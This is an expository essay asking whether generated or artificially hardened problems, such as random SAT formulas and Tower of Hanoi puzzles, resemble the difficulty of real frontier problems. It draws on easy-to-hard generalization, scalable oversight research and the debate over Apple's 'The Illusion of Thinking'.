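# Does artificially constructed task difficulty resemble the difficulty of real frontier problems?

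## Why hard test problems are built, and what it would mean for them to resemble real ones

Easy-to-hard generalization is the ability of a machine-learning model to do well on hard problems after training or supervision on easy ones only. This would be very useful because people can supply much more good training material for easy problems than for hard ones. Developers teach a language model (a program that learns from a huge body of text to write more of it) partly by showing it correct answers or rating the answers it writes. The answers and ratings people supply become less reliable as problems get harder. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), a study of models trained on easy human-written questions and tested on hard ones, mentions physics problems so specialised that PhD students and PhD holders get as many as 40%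 of them wrong. The extreme case is a frontier problem, which experts have not solved or could not solve until recently, and which has no answer key while it remains open.

This worries people who want to supervise AI systems on work that humans cannot judge. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, by the alignment researcher Jan Leike (2023), describes the problem with a graph in which the difficulty of the tasks models can attempt rises with AI progress, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not. One response is to train models on tasks people can evaluate and rely on the training to carry over to the rest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), treats this as one of two leading candidates for training AI agents to do safety research. The drawback it identifies is that somebody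 has to predict how the training will carry over, since nobody can directly measure performance on the tasks that matter.

They are mostly concerned with "fuzzy" tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree about what a good answer is. Mathematical proof is at the other end of the scale, because an expert or a proof-checking program can confirm a new result. But open problems are still a poor test of a training method, because a method that solves none of them scores zero whether it came close or made no progress.

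Researchers therefore use stand-ins. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave their models solutions to the three lower levels of competition mathematics problems, but only the questions for the two upper levels. They compare the upper levels to the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous mathematical questions that were open when the list appeared. But the upper-level problems had known answers, which the researchers held back for scoring. Leike wanted a test task to come from the real world, be too hard for people to evaluate directly, and have a known right answer. These demands conflict, but a researcher who gives up the first can easily meet the other two. Researchers who build artificially difficult tasks more or less do this.

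### How to make a problem harder on purpose

A generator is a program that produces problems together with their answers, and artificial difficulty is difficulty set by a generator's parameter. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) provides an early and clear example. One of its five tasks starts from a random permutation, a rule that sends each of the numbers 1 to 64 to a different number in the same range. The task is to find where a given number ends up after *k* applications of the rule, which an ordinary program can compute instantly. A model may well have read last year's exam paper and its solutions, but there are about 10<sup>89</sup> permutations of 64 items, so a model that answers correctly here has almost certainly not memorised the instance.

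Raising *k* gives a longer chain. Chain length is the number of dependent steps that a given method needs to reach the answer, so it depends on the method. For *k* = 63, someone who looks up the rule once per application needs 63 look-ups, but someone who can already answer questions about *k* = 31 needs only three steps, applying the 31-fold rule twice and then the plain rule once.

A second way to make a task harder is to enlarge the instance. Christiano and colleagues started training with permutations of 8 items and raised the size towards 64 each time the model reached 85% accuracy. In another of their tasks, finding the shortest route through a random network, the same parameter sets the number of junctions. Larger instances often require longer chains of steps, but not always, since looking up one entry in a bigger table still takes one step.

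The remaining way to make a test problem hard is to add distractors, irrelevant material that makes the relevant part harder to find or use. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and asked models to pick the correct one. They then chose one solution in each pair at random and gave it a conspicuous feature unrelated to its correctness, such as extra exclamation marks or a character in the prompt who agreed with it. Methods that had worked on the clean problems did worse, especially with the most conspicuous additions. The distractors were meant to make the problems more realistic, rather than more convenient to test with. They argue that the usual test sets are too clean, and that results on them may be too optimistic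 about real tasks, where a model might rely on some striking feature other than the truth.

Test problems built to resemble real ones may still differ from them. Leike has proposed a partly constructed test, in which researchers take a real answer from an AI system, deliberately put a flaw in it, and see whether an evaluator finds the flaw. In his 2023 talk, an audience member objected that an evaluator might learn to notice the tampering itself, whatever the flaw. Leike (2024) returned to the idea in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and conceded that natural-looking flaws are quite difficult to produce. Similarly, any problem generator may leave recognizable patterns in its problems, and a model may get good at exploiting those patterns.

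### What "resemble" could mean

Natural difficulty is the difficulty of problems that came from research, work or human-written exams, where nobody set the difficulty with a parameter. Hase and colleagues list several reasons for calling a problem hard: only specialists can solve it, it takes people longer, people are less sure of their answer, equally expert people disagree about it, or the known method is reliable but requires a lot of resources. A task generator mainly controls how much work a problem takes. The list also leaves out what usually makes a frontier problem hard, which is that no method for solving it exists yet.

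To ask whether artificial difficulty resembles natural difficulty is therefore to ask at least three things:

1. Do the same features cause failure? If models fail on built problems because small errors pile up over many steps, is that also why they fail on natural ones?
2. Do the same models rank highest? Researchers measure this with a rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1 saying how far two measures put the same items in the same order.
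3. Do the same training methods help? This is a question about transfer, meaning improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another.

A case can support one of these kinds of resemblance and not another. Rankings may agree simply because larger and better-trained models do better at nearly everything, so a high rank correlation is little help in explaining why any of them fail. Training on built problems might help with natural ones by teaching a general habit, such as checking one's work, even though models fail on the two sets for different reasons. Models can also fail on both sets for the same reason, but learn a shortcut in training that works only on the generator's output. Agreement in rankings may be enough for someone choosing a model. Someone who wants to train on built problems and then trust the result on open ones needs the training to transfer, and would like to know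 the cause of failure as well, because transfer to problems without answers cannot be measured in advance.

### Many easy steps

One respectable argument for considering long constructed problems a good model of hard real ones is that hard problems are mostly large collections of easy ones.

Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a project description from a research organisation that studied how to divide up reasoning, illustrates the idea with a thought experiment. A person with a computer can answer some questions in 15 minutes. They could answer many more if, during that time, they could hand tasks to 100 very fast copies of themselves, each with 15 minutes of subjective time. Each copy could then have 100 assistants of its own, which makes 10,100 helpers after two rounds, and the process could continue. Ought leaves open which tasks, if any, could not be done this way.

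Christiano and colleagues turned this into a training method called iterated amplification. A person splits a question too hard to answer directly into subquestions, has the current model answer them, and combines the answers. The model is then trained to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. On the five generated tasks, models trained this way learned at worst modestly more slowly than models trained on the true answers. The method needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while direct training took tens of millions of examples.

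Their reason for expecting the same of real tasks is that the method requires little. Dividing the work can be very inefficient, as long as several copies together do at least slightly better than one. The copies can work one after another, so the method can also handle tasks that are hard to do in parallel. Human organisations outperform individuals in many fields despite office politics and conflicting incentives, which the copies don't have. The running example is choosing between two designs for a transit system, a judgment that splits into usefulness, cost and risk, and then into routes, groups of riders, comparable projects and so on.

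If this is right, a model that can complete a long series of easy steps without missing one has most of what a hard problem requires. But the experiments do not establish it. A hand-written algorithm did all the splitting, on tasks that came with a known way to split them, and Christiano and colleagues say the results give no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), a later paper on supervision, offers its method partly for tasks that are not easy to decompose.

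### One missing idea

Psychologists who study insight explain difficulty differently. In Stellan Ohlsson's account, past experience leads a solver to represent a problem in a particular way, and that representation determines which solutions the solver will consider. If none of those works, the solver reaches an impasse, and more effort of the same kind does not help. Changing the representation does help, and the solver may then finish in seconds.

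In *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999) gave participants false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks. Every equation could be made true by moving exactly one stick, so the length of the solution cannot explain any difference in difficulty. Among 20 students in Hamburg, the median time was 40 seconds for problems that required moving a stick from one numeral to another. It was the full 300 seconds allowed for III = III + III, which is solved by turning the upright stick of the plus sign on its side to make III = III = III. Ohlsson's theory had predicted this order because people give up the assumption that numbers are fixed more readily than the assumption that an equation has to specify a calculation. In a second round with new problems of the same types, the medians fell to between 10 and 42 seconds,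 and the differences between types were no longer significant. Some participants had been shown the missing idea, because the experimenters revealed the solution whenever time ran out. Even so, one exposure to the idea was enough to make the hardest type about as easy as the easiest.

*Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving* (Metcalfe and Wiebe, 1987) provides the best-known evidence that such problems also *feel* different. In the main experiment, psychology students worked on classic insight puzzles and school algebra exercises. Before each set of five, they ranked the problems by how likely they thought they were to solve them within four minutes. Every 15 seconds while they worked, they marked a line running from "cold" to "hot" to show how near they felt to a solution. On algebra problems they solved, the marks moved gradually towards "hot" over the last minute. On the insight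 puzzles, the marks barely moved until the students found the answer.

The students' advance rankings were also more accurate for algebra than for the insight puzzles. Metcalfe and Wiebe compared each student's ranking with what the student then solved, using a rank correlation called gamma. It averaged 0.40 for algebra and 0.08 for the insight puzzles, which was not distinguishable from zero. The puzzles did have a stable order of difficulty, since the whole group's success rate predicted individual results well (0.77), but the students could not tell that order in advance. An earlier experiment in the same paper found a weaker form of the same contrast in warmth between insight puzzles and multi-step puzzles, such as moving discs between pegs.

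This evidence has weaknesses. Metcalfe and Wiebe admit that they had no well-defined criterion for an insight problem and relied largely on what other authors had called one. *The Penny Drops*, a 2018 article on cryptic crosswords, describes a circular definition in much of this literature, where insight problems are those that require insight and insight is what happens when people solve them. Later results on warmth are mixed. Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues (2018), in *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles*, again found the sudden rise when solvers reported an "Aha!", but the 2016 article *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, which had people work out magic tricks, found no difference in warmth. The matchstick problems are stronger evidence here because they don't depend on solvers' reports of their feelings, and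 they separate the length of a solution from the difficulty of thinking of it. But they are still small puzzles that some people solve in under a minute, and extending the results to open research problems is a guess, though a natural one.

### An invented example

The two pictures predict different things about what would help. The numbers below are made up to show how.

Task A has 100 steps. A model does each step correctly with probability 0.98, and any mistake ruins the answer, so it solves the task about 13% of the time (0.98<sup>100</sup>). Task B needs one idea, which the model finds in 1% of attempts, and then three steps of the same kind. The model solves it about 0.9% of the time (0.01 × 0.98<sup>3</sup>).

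| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, steps 98% reliable | 13% | 0.9% |
| One attempt, steps 99% reliable | 37% | 1.0% |
| Ten attempts, steps 98% reliable | 76% | 9% |

Halving the error rate per step nearly triples the success rate on Task A but barely changes it on Task B. With perfect steps, the success rate would be 100% on A and 1% on B. The two tasks can also rank models differently. Suppose a careful model gets 99% of steps right and finds the idea in 0.5% of attempts, while a more inventive model gets 98% of steps right and finds the idea in 2% of attempts. The careful model does better on Task A, by 37% to 13%, and the inventive model does better on Task B, by 1.9% to 0.5%.

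The last row of the table is an instance of pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct; here *k* is 10. This suggests a reply to the decomposition view, because many assistants can each try to find the idea. A hundred independent attempts would solve Task B about 61% of the time, provided that somebody can recognise the right answer among them. That result depends heavily on the 1% chance of finding the idea. If the chance were one in a billion, no practical number of attempts would be enough. The result depends just as much on the attempts being independent. If the model always found the idea on one problem in a hundred and never on the other ninety-nine, its average on a single attempt would be the same, but further attempts would add almost nothing.

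The same arithmetic applies to training. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a model tries problems and receives a reward when a program confirms the answer, so generators with built-in answers suit the method well. In a batch of eight attempts at Task A, at least one succeeds about 68% of the time, which gives the training something to reinforce. For Task B, the figure is about 7%. In the other 93% of batches, every attempt earns the same reward of zero. Practice on Task A would do little to change this, because it makes individual steps more reliable, and Task B has only three steps.

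## Random and industrial satisfiability problems

Researchers have compared constructed problems with natural ones for longer in satisfiability than in any other field. Both kinds come in the same format, and the same programs can attempt both.

A satisfiability problem (SAT for short) asks whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. The conditions concern variables, each of which is either true or false. Here is an instance with three variables and three conditions, or clauses:

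- A or B
- not A, or C
- not B, or not C

A clause holds if at least one of its parts, called literals, is true. Two of the eight ways to set the variables satisfy all three clauses. One makes A and C true and B false, and the other makes B true and A and C false. Adding the clause "not A, or B" rules out the first, and adding "A or C" rules out the second, which leaves no solution. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether a set of clauses has a solution. Checking a proposed solution is trivial, but the number of possible settings doubles with every added variable, and no known method is fast on every instance.

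### Where the hard random instances are

A program generates a random instance from a given number of variables and clauses. For each clause, it draws three different variables and puts "not" in front of each with probability one half. Unlike the generators described earlier, this one does not supply the answer, so a solver has to find it. The method is attractive because it can produce problems in large numbers. Crawford and Auton (1996) needed several million for one set of experiments and found it hard to imagine collecting that many in any other way.

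Most problems made this way are easy, though, and making them hard took some thought. Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), found this with graph colouring, the task of colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Earlier researchers had reported that random networks were almost always easy to colour. Cheeseman and colleagues wrote a few rules for simplifying a network without search, such as deleting a point with so few neighbours that a colour will always be left for it. The rules reduced every "hard" network the team had carefully built by hand to a trivial one.

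The remaining hard cases lay near the boundary between solvable and unsolvable networks. A network with few links has many valid colourings, so a search soon finds one. With many links, every attempt fails early, so the search quickly establishes that no colouring exists. Near the boundary, a network has many near-solutions that differ greatly from each other, and a search can follow one almost to the end before it fails and has to go back. Cheeseman and colleagues found the same pattern in satisfiability and in two problems about routes.

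Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, used the boundary to build a benchmark of random formulas that really were hard. For clauses of three literals, it lies at about 4.27 clauses per variable, or about 427 clauses for 100 variables. This number can't be derived from the average number of solutions alone. Each clause rules out one eighth of all settings of the variables, so a formula with 100 variables and 427 clauses has on average 2<sup>100</sup> × (7/8)<sup>427</sup>, or about 220,000, solutions. The average is this high because a minority of formulas have very many solutions, while many others have none.

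The boundary is only a guide to where hard instances are common. Gent and Walsh (1994) found occasional very hard formulas in regions where nearly all are easy. Formulas with only two literals per clause also have a sharp boundary, at one clause per variable, yet fast methods solve all of them. In *Determining Computational Complexity from Characteristic 'Phase Transitions'*, Monasson, Zecchina and colleagues (1999) connected this difference in difficulty to the kind of transition. They found that the work grows exponentially with formula size where the transition is discontinuous, and much more slowly where it is continuous.

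### Large and easy, small and hard

Industrial instances come from practical problems. For example, an engineer checking a chip design can write a formula whose solutions describe ways the chip could malfunction. If the formula has no solution, the design is free of those faults. Other instances come from software checking, scheduling, planning and attacks on ciphers.

Solvers that do well on industrial instances do badly on random ones, and vice versa, so competitions put the two in separate tracks. The 100 industrial instances in the 2008 SAT Race had about 257,000 variables on average. *Towards Industrial-Like Random SAT Instances* (Ansótegui, Bonet and Levy, 2009) reports that a specialised solver can solve some industrial instances with hundreds of thousands of variables in seconds. The paper also tested solvers on random formulas with just 390 variables, near the boundary between satisfiable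 and unsatisfiable formulas. Minisat, a leading solver for industrial instances, took a median of about 15 minutes, while kcnfs, a solver specialised in random formulas, took 24 seconds. Size alone is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, as it is in puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi, whose solutions can be very long without being hard to find.

The way solvers like minisat work explains part of this. They use conflict-driven clause learning, a method that dates from the mid-1990s. The solver sets one variable, works out which other settings this forces, and continues until some clause fails. It then traces the failure to a combination of earlier settings and adds a clause forbidding that combination, so that it never explores the combination again.

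*On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016) explains what limits this method. The solver derives every added clause from earlier ones using only resolution, the rule that "A or B" and "not A, or C" together imply "B or C". When a formula has no solution, the added clauses together form a proof that it has none, and the solver cannot finish in fewer steps than the shortest such proof requires. For random formulas over a certain range of ratios, mathematicians have proved that the shortest proof is almost always exponentially long. A better rule for choosing the next variable cannot remove this limit. Industrial formulas can't all be like this, or solvers would not be able to solve them, and researchers have spent about two decades trying to identify what makes them different.

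### What industrial instances have in common

Industrial instances use their variables more unevenly than random ones, and this is the easiest difference to measure. *Scale-Free Random SAT Instances* (Ansótegui, Bonet and Levy, 2017) analyzes the 2008 industrial instances, which contain nearly 26 million variables that appear an average of 13.6 times each. In a uniformly random formula with the same average, most variables would appear close to that many times. In the industrial instances, almost 90% appear less often than the average and more than 60% appear six times or fewer, while a small fraction appear an enormous number of times. The counts roughly follow a power law with exponent 2.22, so variables with twice as many appearances are between four and five times rarer.

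The variables in industrial problems also fall into groups, or communities, in a network that links two variables if they occur in the same clause. Modularity measures how well such a network divides into communities. It is the share of links that stay inside a community, minus the share expected if the links were random. A network of ten equal communities with no links between them would score 0.9. In other kinds of network, scores above 0.7 are rare.

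In *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances*, Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues (2016) measured modularity in 18 families of instances from a 2013 competition. Ten families averaged above 0.8, and one of these, a family of hardware-checking problems, reached 0.97. Random formulas near the boundary scored between 0.15 and 0.19. But one family of cipher problems scored only 0.24, so high modularity is not universal among industrial instances.

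The third proposed difference, that industrial instances have small backdoors, would explain the most if it holds generally. A backdoor is a set of variables such that, once they have values, simplification solves the rest of the formula without further search. If a formula with a million variables had a backdoor of 20, a solver given those 20 would need to try at most 2<sup>20</sup> settings, about a million, instead of 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>. Ansótegui and colleagues treat this difference as established. Mull and colleagues accept only that some structured instances seem to have small backdoors, and that backdoor size is correlated with solver performance. They note that estimating backdoor size takes so much computation that researchers have done it only in limited experiments, which may not represent most large industrial instances.

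### Copying the uneven use of variables

Researchers wanted random instances that behave like industrial ones because industrial instances are scarce, they come one at a time instead of in graded sizes, and the people who write solvers may have seen them before a competition. A 1997 list of ten challenges for the field included generating realistic random instances.

Ansótegui and colleagues tried in 2009 to reproduce the uneven use of variables. Their scale-free model works like the ordinary random generator except that it numbers the variables and draws variable *i* with probability proportional to *i*<sup>−β</sup>. When β (beta) is 0, all variables are equally likely, as in the ordinary generator. Raising β concentrates the draws on the first few variables. A β of 0.82 best fitted the 2008 industrial instances. At that value, the generator draws the first variable nearly 300 times as often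 as the thousandth.

A formula can match the counts without behaving like an industrial one, so they also tested the generated formulas with two solvers: minisat, which specializes in industrial instances, and kcnfs, which specializes in random ones. If the formulas have the relevant features of industrial instances, minisat should be faster, even though the formulas are random. For each value of β, they stayed near the boundary between solvable and unsolvable, and increased the number of variables until a third solver, satz, took a median of roughly 100 seconds. They then timed the solvers on 200 formulas.

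| β | Variables | Clauses per variable | minisat, median seconds | kcnfs, median seconds | minisat time ÷ kcnfs time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | 4.25 | 915 | 24 | 38 |
| 0.25 | 450 | 4.16 | 669 | 31 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 800 | 3.73 | 220 | 43 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 2,100 | 2.87 | 124 | 426 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 5,500 | 1.72 | 81 | 10,000 (time limit) | 0.008 or less |

Minisat overtakes kcnfs between β = 0.5 and β = 0.75. The reversal depends on the kind of unevenness. In another version of the generator, where the probabilities fell off geometrically instead of by a power law, minisat came closer to kcnfs but never overtook it.

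This is a good test because it compares how solvers behave on the formulas, not just what the formulas look like. It is still fairly weak, since two solvers can finish in the right order for reasons unrelated to any resemblance to industrial formulas. Ansótegui and colleagues list several ways in which their formulas still differed from industrial ones. Minisat did no better than satz on them, although it beats satz on several industrial instances. All the clauses had the same length. The formulas were also tiny by industrial standards, with at most a few thousand variables, and solvers spent only a minute or two on each.

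They therefore let clause lengths follow a power law as well. With 500,000 variables, minisat now took a median of about 4 seconds, satz 344 seconds, and march, another solver specialized for random formulas, 5,121 seconds. These results look much more like those on industrial formulas. However, the large differences came from formulas with solutions. On those without solutions, satz and march needed only around 10 seconds, probably because the generator had produced many short clauses that shared the same very common variables and soon contradicted each other.

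The 2017 paper gives a mathematical reason to expect this kind of trouble. With three literals per clause, once β exceeds 2/3, the most likely source of a contradiction is a small core of clauses about the most frequently used variables. At the industrial value of 0.82, according to the formula in Ansótegui and colleagues, that core lies among roughly the 75 most common variables, however many variables the instance has. A researcher could enlarge such an instance a thousandfold without making the contradiction much harder to find. So matching how often variables occur in industrial instances makes size less useful as a difficulty parameter.

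### Copying the communities

Giráldez-Cru and Levy, in *A Modularity-Based Random SAT Instances Generator* (2015), copied the communities instead. Their generator divides the variables into equal groups. With a chosen probability, it draws all the variables of a clause from one group, and otherwise draws each from a different group. With ten groups and a probability of 0.9, the expected modularity is at least 0.8, about the industrial level. Their formulas passed a similar solver test, because clause-learning solvers were faster when modularity was high and solvers suited to random formulas were faster when it was low.

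Mull and colleagues replied that community structure by itself probably does not explain why solvers succeed on industrial problems. Their first argument is a worst-case construction that combines ten copies of any very hard formula, with the variables renamed so that the copies share none. The combined formula has a modularity of at least 0.9 but is no easier to solve than the original. High modularity therefore cannot guarantee that an instance is easy.

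Nobody had really claimed a guarantee, and industrial formulas don't consist of ten copies of the same unsatisfiable formula. The second argument is stronger because it concerns typical formulas from Giráldez-Cru and Levy's generator. Mull and colleagues proved that if the number of communities grows more slowly than the tenth root of the number of variables, clause-learning solvers almost always need exponential time on the generator's unsatisfiable formulas. These formulas can be as modular as industrial ones.

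The tenth root is a severe restriction, since multiplying the number of variables by 1,000 only doubles it. The result must also fail when there are enough sufficiently small communities, because at least one will almost certainly be unsatisfiable on its own and give a short proof. Mull and colleagues tested cases in between by running minisat on formulas whose number of communities grew faster than the tenth root, and its running time still grew exponentially. The running time depended mostly on the size of each community. With about 270 variables per community, formulas with 165,000 variables in total took only about three times as long as formulas with 3,000.

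So communities do help, as Mull and colleagues say. They also point out that a change from, say, 2 to the power √*n* steps to 2 to the power of the fourth root of *n* could make an intractable problem manageable, even though the growth is still exponential. For 10,000 variables, it is the difference between 2<sup>100</sup> steps and 1,024. They argue that industrial instances probably have further structure that the generator leaves out. *Locality in Random SAT Instances* (2017) later combined power-law variable use and communities in what it describes as the first random model with both.

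### Harder than the real ones

Random formulas made minisat look weaker than it was on industrial problems, whereas the natural worry is that constructed problems are too easy and flatter a method. Somebody who judged minisat by random formulas near the boundary would have concluded that it struggled at 390 variables, and would have had no reason to try it on a chip problem with hundreds of thousands. Random formulas also ranked the solvers wrongly, which is arguably worse, since a uniform overestimate of difficulty would have left the best solver on top. People designed these solvers by hand, so there was no training to transfer, but design work aimed at one kind of instance often didn't help on the other.

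Competition instances may make industrial problems look easier than they are. Somebody thought these problems were worth writing as formulas, probably with solvers' abilities in mind, and even so some are not solved by any entrant.

The larger limit is that neither kind of instance required a new concept. A solver receives a finite list of clauses and a complete set of rules for working on them, so all the difficulty is in the amount of search. People had to work out how to express a chip's behaviour in clauses and had to invent clause learning, but they did both before the solver started. Satisfiability therefore shows that artificial and natural difficulty can differ even when both are purely a matter of search, but it gives no direct evidence about problems for which the method is missing.

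## Tower of Hanoi and the difference between a long solution and a hard problem

In June 2025 a team at Apple published a much-discussed test of language models on constructed puzzles. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that a program can enlarge one piece at a time:

- In Tower of Hanoi, a stack of discs has to move from the first of three pegs to the third, one disc at a time, and a larger disc may never sit on a smaller one.
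- In Checker Jumping, a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones swap places by sliding forward into the single empty space or jumping over one checker of the other colour.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, lettered blocks start in two stacks and have to end up in one, in a given order, with one spare place to put things.

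"The Illusion of Thinking" criticizes mathematics benchmarks because models may have seen the questions in training and because nobody can adjust the difficulty. It cites AIME, an American school competition. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, but models did worse, perhaps because the older questions were in their training data. With a puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi, the experimenter can change the size and keep everything else the same. The prompt contains all the rules, and a simulator can check every move.

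The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and between the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart V3. OpenAI's o3-mini was also tested. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and most could write up to 64,000 tokens (pieces of words). The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on the smallest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and all the models failed on large ones. Near the point of failure, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their token limits.

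Shojaee and colleagues call the number of moves a puzzle requires its compositional depth. This is the chain length for a solver who works out one move after another. Within each puzzle, accuracy fell as the number of moves rose. Between puzzles there was no such pattern:

| Puzzle | Fewest moves at size *N* | Size at which models failed | Moves at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 | about 8 discs | 255 |
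| Checker Jumping | (*N* + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | roughly proportional to *N* | 3 pairs | 11 |

Models that could make about a hundred correct moves in Tower of Hanoi made their first mistake in River Crossing at about the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the models' training data. They conclude that move counts are useful for tracking a model's performance within one puzzle but not for comparing puzzles. This is a substantial limitation, because extrapolating to research problems requires a measure that works across kinds of problem.

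### One idea and 32,767 moves

Three discs are enough to show why Tower of Hanoi solutions get longer without getting harder to find. Suppose all three start on the left peg. The largest can't move to the right peg until the other two are out of the way, so the solution has three stages:

1. Move the two smaller discs to the middle peg. This takes three moves: small disc to the right, medium disc to the middle, small disc on top of it.
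2. Move the large disc to the right peg.
3. Move the two smaller discs onto it, again in three moves: small disc to the left, medium disc to the right, small disc on top of it.

That makes seven moves. For four discs, the solver uses the seven-move solution to clear the top three, moves the largest, and uses the seven-move solution again, which makes 15. Every extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, or about nine hours at one move per second, but require no idea that the three-disc puzzle didn't. The solver can even follow a rule that needs no planning. On every other move, the solver moves the smallest disc one peg further round in the same direction, and on the moves in between, makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc where it is.

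The doubling also makes failure look more sudden than it is. If a solver has an independent 0.995 probability of getting each move right, it will complete five discs 86% of the time, seven discs 53%, eight discs 28%, nine discs 8% and ten discs less than 1%. Plotted against the number of discs, this looks like a collapse, but the solver's accuracy on each move stays the same. DeepSeek-R1's results were not far from this, with 18% at eight discs and a collapse at nine.

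A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the failures, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs, but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest twelve-disc solution are exactly the ten-disc solution, so the model was failing on moves it could make correctly in the smaller puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 with random sampling switched off, so that it always wrote its most likely next token, and it still collapsed, at eight discs. Random sampling therefore didn't cause that collapse, but accumulated errors could still have done so, since a model's most likely next token can be wrong.

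With the recursive procedure for Tower of Hanoi written out in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The researchers found this more surprising, but one would expect it if the models already knew the procedure and could not carry it out reliably. The same experiment on Checker Jumping is harder to interpret. The procedure in that prompt was a general search that tries each possible move and backs up when it gets stuck, so a model following it would still have had to find the solution.

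Blocks World solutions are short by comparison. Their length grows roughly in line with the number of blocks, and the four-block version needs only seven moves, but DeepSeek-R1 solved that version just 44% of the time. The solver begins with B on A in one stack and D on C in another, and has to build D, B, C, A from the bottom up where the first stack stood. With three places to put blocks, there are never more than six legal moves at a time, but a reasonable-looking move can bury a block that the solver will soon need. The obvious opening, putting B in the empty place and A on top of it, leads to a solution of eight moves or more. The seven-move solution starts by putting B on D, even though D has to be placed first, because this leaves the empty place for A. The simulator accepted longer solutions too, but any solution requires a kind of looking ahead that Tower of Hanoi doesn't require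 of someone who knows the rule.

### A comment meant as a joke

Within days of the Apple paper, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapses came from the design of the experiments. Lawsen says the AI model Claude Opus did most of the writing. One argument was that a full list of moves can exceed the models' token limit. At about ten tokens per move, the list for 15 discs takes some 328,000 tokens, five times the limit. Lawsen therefore asked several models for a program that prints the 15-disc solution. They succeeded nearly every time, in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen notes that there were too few trials for proper statistics.

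The comment spread widely. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes the comment's author, Lawsen, later explaining that it was "obvious satire" which readers had taken for serious research, and then admitting "I'd messed up". In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called the comment an error-ridden joke and held that the Apple paper was still basically correct.

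Lawsen's paper was a joke, but its arguments may still be good, so each has to be judged separately. The argument that models run out of space fails for the puzzle sizes that matter. Listing the moves for eight discs takes about 2,550 tokens, and even the list for twelve would fit within the limit. Lawsen's corrected version accepts that models fail well before they run out of space, and proposes that they choose to stop early. Shojaee and colleagues answer this well in the revised version of their paper, which reports that on eight discs the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. A model that was only saving space would cut its list short and would have no reason to include an illegal move.

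The program test is more useful. It shows that the models could produce the method for Tower of Hanoi, so a missing idea can't have caused their failures. It does not show that they could have found the method themselves, because the recursive program is a standard textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues say they did not allow tools because models have probably seen programs for all four puzzles, and they wanted to test whether a model can carry out a long series of steps by itself. That is a reasonable test, but it measures reliability. The 15-disc puzzle takes a chain of 32,767 steps for a model that lists the moves and perhaps a dozen for a model that writes the program.

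Lawsen's strongest objection concerned River Crossing. The original experiments included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution. The revised paper drops them, with the mild explanation that larger groups need a bigger boat, which changes the nature of the puzzle. It also points out that the models had already failed with three pairs, where a solution exists. That defends the finding of an early collapse, but the original paper's graphs still counted failures on unsolvable puzzles as failures of reasoning.

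The most informative replication is *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), which used a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, the model was asked for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the last one had reached. It still failed at around eight discs, even though no single answer was long. This is further evidence against the argument that models fail because they run out of room to write the solution. It doesn't show how much of the failure comes from small errors adding up, since all 255 moves for eight discs still had to be right. In a second version, two copies of the model took turns. They did worse, struggling from four discs onwards, and often moved discs back and forth legally without making progress.

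On River Crossing, they used only puzzles that have solutions and ran each one ten times. The model reliably solved the largest, which had 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest had only four or five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle may be simple because, with room for four, one pair can stay with the boat and take the others across one pair at a time. Nobody is ever separated from their agent, and everyone is across after 197 crossings. As in Tower of Hanoi, the solution is one idea repeated many times. That method doesn't work with a boat for three, which can get at most five pairs across.

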